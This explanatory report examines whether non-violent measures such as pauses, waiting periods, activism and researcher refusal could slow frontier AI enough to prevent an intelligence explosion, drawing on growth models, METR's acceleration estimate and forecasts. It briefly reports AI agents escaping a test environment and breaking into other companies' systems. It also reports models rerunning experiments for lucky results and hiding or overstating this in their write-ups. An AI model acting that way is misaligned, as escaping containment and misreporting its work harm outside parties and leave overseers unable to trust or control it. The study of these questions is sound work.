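# Can non-violent action slow frontier AI enough to prevent an intelligence explosion?

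## What would be slowed, by whom and by what means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In 2026 those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which use their current models to help build the next ones. Some researchers, campaigners and company heads fear that this practice could lead to an intelligence explosion (also called runaway recursive self-improvement), in which AI progress accelerates because AI does the research that produces better AI. It would end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many of those who fear this want to slow frontier AI development, but they disagree about how much, by what means and whether it is possible.

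### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. In a passage that Gizmodo reproduces, Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

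"Unquestionably" is stronger than the premises allow, because each machine might design a successor that is only slightly better and takes more resources to build, until the gains run out. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI that improves AI may produce an explosion, merely multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out quickly. Recent work tends to define the explosion by its speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it as a dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. That paper focuses on an explosion driven by better software alone, without better or more plentiful chips, and calls the evidence that this could happen preliminary. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study with leading AI researchers, reports that they disagree about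 the risks, the timing and whether an explosion is possible at all.

Good's steps also show three levers, or points at which someone can act to change the speed of AI development. Somebody has to build a machine that is good at AI research, somebody has to put it to that work, and the machine needs compute (the computing work used to train, test and run AI models, or the chips that do it).

### Preventing, delaying, stretching

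An action on any of these levers could have three quite different results:

- Prevention. The explosion does not happen, because nobody builds AI that could set it off or nobody lets such AI do the research.
- Delay. The explosion starts later than it would have, by some stated time, and then runs as fast as before.
- A slower run. The explosion starts, but takes longer to get from automated research to superintelligence.

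Suppose AI would take over AI research in January of some year and reach superintelligence in July. A two-month delay moves the dates to March and September. A slower intelligence explosion might still start in January but reach superintelligence the following spring, which gives people more time at the stage when the systems are most dangerous and most informative to study. Prevention removes the second date. Whether a limit prevents or delays superintelligence depends on how long the limit lasts, so a ban that governments repeal after ten years is a delay.

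Delaying a training run can postpone an intelligence explosion without preventing it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, though he thought this slightly too low. The estimated effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime.

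The same post has an example of a slower run, based on a waiting period that Amodei has proposed. For a set time after training, initially 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a new model to improve future models. Lifland's group tracks two milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that fully automates AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) comes later and can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five, so the time between them would grow by very roughly one and a half to three months. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

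### What counts as slowing AI

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote the essay that did most to put the subject in order. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counted any of three things as slowing dangerous AI:

1. AI progress in general becomes slower, as it would if funding for the field fell.
2. Effort moves from work that leads more directly to danger to other work. Widespread worry about very large models, for example, might send people and money elsewhere.
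3. Developers halt whole categories of work until they can be strongly confident that it is safe. For some systems that could mean never.

This definition is wide enough to include people who don't intend to slow anything but cause delay by insisting on safety before a particular step. The three parts also lead to different outcomes. A fall in funding can delay an explosion or stretch it out, but it is hard to see how it would prevent one unless the fall were permanent. The third part could prevent one if it halted AI that does AI research and everyone who could do that work respected the halt. The second overlaps with differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of slowing everything.

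Two narrower terms have since come into use. A pause halts the improvement of frontier capabilities for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing deliberately limits how fast those capabilities advance, without necessarily halting them. The difference matters politically because several people who now argue for pacing reject a pause.

### Three routes

Grace noticed that the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of terrorism, sabotage or a utopian world agreement, and then drop the subject. Grace instead listed ordinary things that people could do. These fall into three groups, according to who acts.

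The first thing that could be slowed is research, by researchers themselves. Scientists can decline to work on making AI more capable and persuade colleagues to do the same. Those who already think their work might kill everyone can organise and refuse together, so that each sacrifices less than they would by refusing alone. They can also agree in advance on precautions for defined situations, such as tighter vetting, changed experiments or a halt to some line of inquiry, as biologists did when they set rules for recombinant DNA experiments at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Researchers can also publish less. Grace sketched a journal that would check a result, announce that it exists, withhold the details, and record who found it first so that the finder loses no credit. Leo Szilárd and other physicists arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

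Political activism tries to change public opinion and, through it, the law. Activists can demonstrate what AI systems can do, appear on television, write opinion pieces and science fiction, stigmatise risky work, and help people who are already worried about AI to organise. Grace argued that if the public broadly condemned AI progress, this would influence job choices, company policies and national laws. Activists can also press governments to regulate chip production and trade.

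The third route is entrepreneurship and investment. Funders can withhold capital, or move it from projects that produce large, poorly understood capabilities to projects that improve understanding. Chip makers can choose their customers. Someone with enough money could buy compute to keep it out of use, or pay people to stop working on frontier AI. The heads of an AI company can slow its work, and slow its rivals by releasing fewer results that would help them.

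Some means and people belong to more than one route. Either a legislature or a seller can reduce the supply of chips, and the founder of an AI company may be a researcher, an employer and a lobbyist. Work on one route can also support another, as when a campaigner shows a senator a researcher's demonstration.

The question covers strikes, hunger strikes, boycotts and peaceful protest, as well as laws, although the state enforces them. It excludes violence against people, threats, and sabotage of laboratories, data centres or chip factories, whoever commits them.

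Some of these means don't require a treaty. Grace pointed out that people coordinate on a huge scale without one. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because they don't want to, and avoids wearing Victorian dress in the street because it is "not done". Countries whose governments have similar interests can also develop similar rules independently. As Grace partly concedes, the sand comparison fits AI only if the technology is so dangerous that building it is bad for the builder too, and only if builders know this. People who expect to survive and grow rich have a reason to go ahead. Much therefore depends on what researchers, executives and voters believe, and on whether anyone can change their minds.

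### From near-taboo to company policy

Before 2022, people who worried about AI seldom proposed slowing it. Grace described "a quasi-taboo on the topic" in the AI safety community, while acknowledging that this was one person's view of a large group. The oldest post in *Slowing Down AI*, an index on LessWrong, a forum where that community debates, dates from February 2022. The idea reached a wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. By 2026 people at the AI companies supported versions of the idea. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,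 and Meta*. In September Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk agreed publicly and that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff the company was considering slowing down. In November Altman and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These statements do not mean that the executives now agree with the campaigners. Amodei still thinks that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak to teach much about the risks, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

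The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and products already on sale could continue, and laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a system's power, so that a threshold could define which runs had to stop. It also conceded that the new regulation it wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped that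 the pause would build the political will for it. No frontier company adopted the pause. If all of them had, the direct result would have been a delay of at most about half a year. The institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) aims instead at prevention, through a prohibition that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work is safe and strong public support for it.

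### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so there is no direct evidence on whether a campaign could stop one. Each kind of indirect evidence has its own gaps.

Theory can identify the quantities that determine whether an intelligence explosion happens, but not their values. For example, it can show that an explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next one easier or faster by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Simulations assume values for these quantities and calculate dates from them. This makes them the best way to compare two policies under the same assumptions, as in Lifland's finding that a waiting period does far more than a six-week delay to pretraining. If the assumptions are wrong, the dates are wrong too, and there is no past explosion to test them on.

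People have held back valuable technologies before. Grace's examples include strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Whether such cases carry over to AI is a matter of judgement, since a vaccine, unlike AI, does not help to develop its successor.

Studying present attempts avoids the problem of analogy, but their effects are hard to separate from other causes. The July 2026 staff letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Campaigners, employees and the accident may each have contributed to that remark,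 but the public record does not show how much.

An experiment that shows a message to a random half of a sample can isolate the message's effect. Researchers can do this for opinions and small acts such as a donation or a signature, but they can't randomly assign boards of directors or parliaments. Surveys cover more people but provide weaker evidence, because they record what respondents say, which may be far from what they do when acting requires sacrifice. In a survey that Grace cites, the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, yet most of the field kept working.

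Forecasts combine all the other evidence into a date or a probability, and are the only evidence that answers the question directly. They are also the hardest to check in time to be useful. In 1965, I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to the entry *I. J. Good* in an online catalogue of superintelligence predictions.

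## How an intelligence explosion would run and how far it has begun

AI companies already hand much of their research work to their own models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is an early form of the feedback loop that Good imagined. The loop will not necessarily speed up, because each advance adds to the research workforce but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, and the pace depends on which effect is stronger.

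### The growth equation

Economists face the same problem with the economy as a whole, where ever more researchers look for ideas that are ever harder to find. Their standard equation, which goes back to Charles Jones's work in the 1990s, applies to AI software as well:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing. E is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.75, twice the effort makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 0.5, software that is four times better improves at half the rate for the same effort.

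As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of better ones, so research effort doubles too. E then grows in step with A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research, written r, are the ratio λ/β. A runaway on fixed hardware requires r above 1, so that each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough, because if r is below 1, progress slows down even if AI does all the research. With r at 0.8, for example, each doubling of the software's level would take longer than the one before.

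### A worked example

If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.5. These values are illustrative, not measured from AI, as is the assumption that the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling raises the growth rate by 19 per cent, so the next takes 0.84 times as long. The doublings take 6 months, then 5, then 4.2 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 38 months.

At that point the equation gives infinitely good software, which is impossible. In practice the hardware would limit how good the software could get, and the equation would stop applying a little earlier. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take about 31 months.

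The same numbers show how differently three kinds of restriction work:

| Research effort | First four doublings (months) | Time to the runaway point |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 6.0, 5.0, 4.2, 3.6 | about 38 months |
| Halved throughout | 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6.0 | about 63 months |
| Stopped once for six months | 6.0, 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, plus the stop | about 44 months |
| Held at its starting level | 7.8, 11.0, 15.6, 22.1 | none while the ceiling holds |

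Halving the effort makes every doubling take 1.7 times as long, but the doublings still get shorter, so the explosion still happens. The six-month stop only adds six months, whether it comes early or late. By the time doublings take a month, the rest of the run would last about six months without the stop, so the stop would roughly double the time left.

The ceiling breaks the feedback loop because better software no longer increases research effort. Discoveries keep getting harder, so each doubling takes longer. By month 38, when unrestricted development would have run away, the software would be nine times as good as at the start. If the ceiling ended then, research effort would jump ninefold and the runaway would follow about 22 months later. The ceiling has to cover the combined effort of people and AI. Freezing the number of chips would not be enough in this example, which already assumes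 that number is fixed.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. A common way to include this is to make research effort a product of two inputs:

E = L^α × C^(1−α)

L is research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and α (alpha) is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows with A but C does not. The condition for a runaway then becomes α × λ/β above 1. In the worked example, giving the two inputs equal weight (α = 0.5) halves the effective returns from 1.5 to 0.75. There is then no runaway, and each doubling takes about 9 per cent longer than the last. A runaway would need α to be above two thirds.

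Even this formula may overstate how much AI researchers could speed up progress, because it assumes that enough of them could make up for any shortage of chips by planning each experiment better. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is exactly 1 in the formula. When it is below 1, the scarcer input caps total research effort. If labour and compute have equal weight, start out in balance and have an elasticity of one half, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double research effort. Progress would speed up for a while, as it would at the start of an explosion, and then level off, so early acceleration is not a reliable sign of a later runaway.

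### Published estimates

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast research effort and software have grown in the past. If effort doubles every year and software doubles 1.4 times a year over a long period, r is about 1.4. In *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated r at roughly 1.4 for computer vision and a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Experiment compute was also growing quickly in those years, so r could be lower on fixed hardware.

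Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published the most detailed case for a software-driven explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concluded from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) put r at the start of such an explosion between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gave about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

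Within that range, progress could fizzle out quickly or accelerate sharply, and the timing depends heavily on r. If the worked example used the median of 1.2, with β still at 0.5 and a first doubling of six months, the doublings would take about 90 months in total instead of 38.

Estimates of the compute bottleneck differ even more. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, fits two models to the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 2.6, which means that labour can readily replace compute. The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the size of frontier models, and gives an elasticity close to zero, which means that extra labour is almost worthless without more chips. The size of the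 bottleneck therefore depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best direct evidence on the loop comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

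METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

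When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. The benchmarks may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR also made a rough guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. However, they thought other factors mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

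Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing so much to AI. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and it is also a reason to want the information public when a law or treaty depends on it. For now, the doubling has some published support, while the 80 per cent rests mostly on METR's judgement. Amodei has likewise attributed the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's ability to build its successors, but he runs Anthropic.

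A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra assumed that AI makes them improve two to three times as fast.
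2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, and experiment compute is the other. If the two have equal weight, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace rises further, to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which fits. But such reports can be unreliable. In METR's 2025 controlled trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, yet believed AI had made them faster. By February 2026, METR thought newer models do speed programmers up, but it no longer considered the trial method reliable (METR, 2026).

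Many specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires a doubling in the pace of progress that AI research plausibly caused. Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR was more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

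### Other causes of the speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These are trained through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to work through a problem before answering. Hardly anyone credited that jump to help from AI agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If AI research assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the industry's frontier to be moving four times as fast as it originally did, and it is not. So perhaps Anthropic benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

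This fits the drop in METR's estimate to 1.4 when it included other developers. Epoch AI also found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. The objection is weaker against the later part of the speed-up. METR allowed for other causes in late 2025, and its 80 per cent figure refers to what keeps progress fast now. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos, the powerful model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, and no lasting change of pace. METR's data includes unreleased models, which fit a lasting change better.

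Evidence from pretraining, an earlier stage of training, also suggests that reasoning models don't fully explain the recent acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. The measure, called perplexity, falls as prediction improves. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm of perplexity, known as pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

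Pretraining comes before the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, so a late start on reasoning training can't directly explain this change. Larger training runs or a greater share of code in the training data might explain it. The change also happened at OpenAI, so it can't show what caused Anthropic's acceleration.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute, has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore miss much of what drives progress, namely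 better software, which a feedback loop can improve without new chips. Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if researchers most need compute for experiments, as in the two-input equation.

### What AI can't yet do alone

AI looks less capable in tests of whether it can carry out a whole research project than it does in METR's estimate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen it to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

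OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Even that smaller gain seemed to come from copying known methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported an improvement in its write-up, but its technique produced none. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance, and their write-ups hid or played down the practice, so a human would have had to check everything.

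Two newer models had probably seen the invention during training, and they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues found something similar with a different test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a newsletter article about the study, points out that most other tests use narrow tasks on which success is easy to verify. Real research often lacks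 an agreed measure of success.

The first test covers only one invention and the second only two papers, and the models in Epoch's main comparison are no longer the newest. The tests also measure something different from METR's estimate. A company can move twice as fast if AI does the coding and runs the experiments while people choose the questions and catch the mistakes. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5, which describes the present better than a yes or no. In the growth equation, E now grows partly with A, but people still limit it, so the simple version in which AI supplies all the research effort does not apply yet.

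### From faster research to a runaway

Davidson's work for Forethought helped make the case for an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first stage now looks much stronger than Davidson used to think, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour. The third looks slightly stronger. If AI did not cause the speed-up, the third stage would look stronger still, because progress must have become easier for some other reason.

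Experiment compute matters in the second stage. Labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a matching acceleration in chips. Davidson thinks this rules out the strictest economic models, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. But a shortage of compute could begin to limit progress later, and some important methods may only prove useful at a scale that fixed hardware can't reach. Davidson considers an explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast, and Davidson does not think society could handle that.

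If compute soon becomes the bottleneck, limiting the chips used for experiments would keep AI progress slow, and there might be no intelligence explosion to prevent. If research labour can easily replace compute, that limit would do much less, and only restricting AI's research work would stop the feedback loop.

### When AI might take over the research

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated now range from next year to well over a decade away. The AI Futures Project is at the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect full automation, a milestone they call Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, follows before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Less than three months earlier, the group member with the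 shortest timelines had given only a 50 per cent chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029.

METR's report was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, and they extrapolate in several ways:

- A straight line through recent gains in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, reaches the first milestone in July or September 2027.
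- The growth of staff's self-reported speed-ups points to the middle of 2028.
- Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated point to late 2027.
- The group's full model of AI progress gives a median of February 2027, if it keeps only the simulated histories that match the 1.7. Requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 as well makes the date later.

The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. All except the self-reports and the task figures start from the recent pace at Anthropic, so an error in METR's estimate would shift several of them at once. The full model also forecast that pace badly, as even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Keeping only the few simulated histories that happened to match does not fix whatever was wrong with the model, and Lifland and colleagues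 say their search for the cause produced no strong conclusion.

Cotra extrapolates an even faster timeline, in which superintelligence would arrive within a year if AI's help keeps compounding as it has recently. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it assumes that no bottleneck, in compute or elsewhere, slows progress.

FutureSearch, which uses AI to make forecasts, has forecast a narrower event. It gives about a 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that its models have crossed the company's threshold for automating machine-learning research. The estimate rests largely on company disclosures, and the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists the threshold as not reached. A company could pass such a threshold some time before reporting it, or define it differently from the AI Futures Project.

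In older surveys, researchers gave much later dates, but for a broader question. In 2023 almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The question covered physical work, which AI research does not need, and the researchers answered it before the arrival of the agents that now write most of the leading companies' code.

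The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait, and gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil still put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Erdil had given much of the reasoning in an earlier essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), which argued that progress depends on experiments and data as well as thinking, so a large supply of automated researchers would not set off a rapid runaway by itself. It also argued that AI still lacked many abilities that human workers take for granted. The AI Futures Project expects AI to gain those abilities in line with the recent trend, whereas Erdil expects this to take much longer.

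## Model estimates of the delay that each kind of limit buys

The AI Futures Project's early dates are based partly on a simulation called the AI Futures Model. Researchers can also use it to estimate how much delay a limit would cause, by changing one rule, such as how soon a company may use a new AI model for research, and comparing the resulting dates with the original ones.

### How the simulation works

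The simulation tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so doubling either one has the same effect. Research improves the software, and research effort depends on human staff, AI labour and the compute available for experiments. As in the growth equation, discoveries get harder as the software improves.

*AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) divides the road to superintelligence into three stages:

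1. Coding. AI improves at programming until it becomes an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole programming staff. People still choose the experiments.
2. Research taste. AI improves at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, it is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
3. The intelligence explosion. AI improves itself until it reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and then superintelligence.

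By the third stage, extra programming help hardly matters because the company has too few chips to run all the experiments it could write. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends mostly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The group runs the simulation many times with different parameter values. In some runs, superintelligence follows SAR within months. In others, progress stops accelerating until the company gets more compute.

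Only some of the parameter values come from data. The group calls the rest intuitive guesses, and a single forecast often needs both. METR measures AI's time horizon, which is the length of programming task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given reliability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, largely because of new measurements. But forecasters also have to judge how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, which nobody can measure yet. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed so impressive.

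The group called this a huge weakness, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. The method still requires a judgement about how large the speed-up would be once AI does all the coding.

The TED-AI dates are less reliable than the SAR dates because the simulation converts research ability into general ability very roughly. Kokotajlo has also said that the simulation is less trustworthy on how fast an intelligence explosion would go than on when AI will automate coding.

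### Waiting periods

Amodei's waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen, would stop a company from immediately using a new model to improve future ones. The rule needs a clear point at which the period begins, but training has no natural one because companies keep saving and improving versions of the same model.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes in detail how such a delay could work. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of the model. For a fixed number of days, the developer may then use that version only for safety testing. It may also continue training it, because blocking training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The rule covers a whole model family as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model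 to complete its wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed. By Lifland's median estimates, a 14-day wait throughout the intelligence explosion would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) runs the same simulation as far as superintelligence and finds a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. Amodei had written that pacing might give an extra year or two, but the paper concludes that this proposal would not.

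The wait adds a limited delay because research continues with the best model that has already completed it, which is only slightly behind the newest. The slowdown is smaller still while people do part of the research. But these slowdowns accumulate, because slightly weaker AI researchers take longer to build the next model, which then has to wait too. And once progress speeds up, a model that is 60 days old is further behind the newest one, so the same wait slows research more.

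In the worked example with r at 1.5, a two-month wait would also delay later doublings more than early ones. The first would come less than a month later, and the tenth more than eight months later, moving from month 31 to about month 40. With the wait, the equation no longer gives infinitely good software at any finite time, because the AI researchers at any moment are two months old and therefore finite in ability. Progress still accelerates without limit, so a wait of fixed length slows an explosion but does not prevent it.

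If the rule covered only large jumps in capability, a company could improve its research models in steps too small to count. Exemptions for smaller models could also let companies avoid the limit. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) examines a Californian bill that would exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. It argues that methods are probably improving so fast that a new model below that threshold could outperform larger models old enough to have completed a wait of several months. A company could also let a start-up do research with the company's newest model and then acquire the results.

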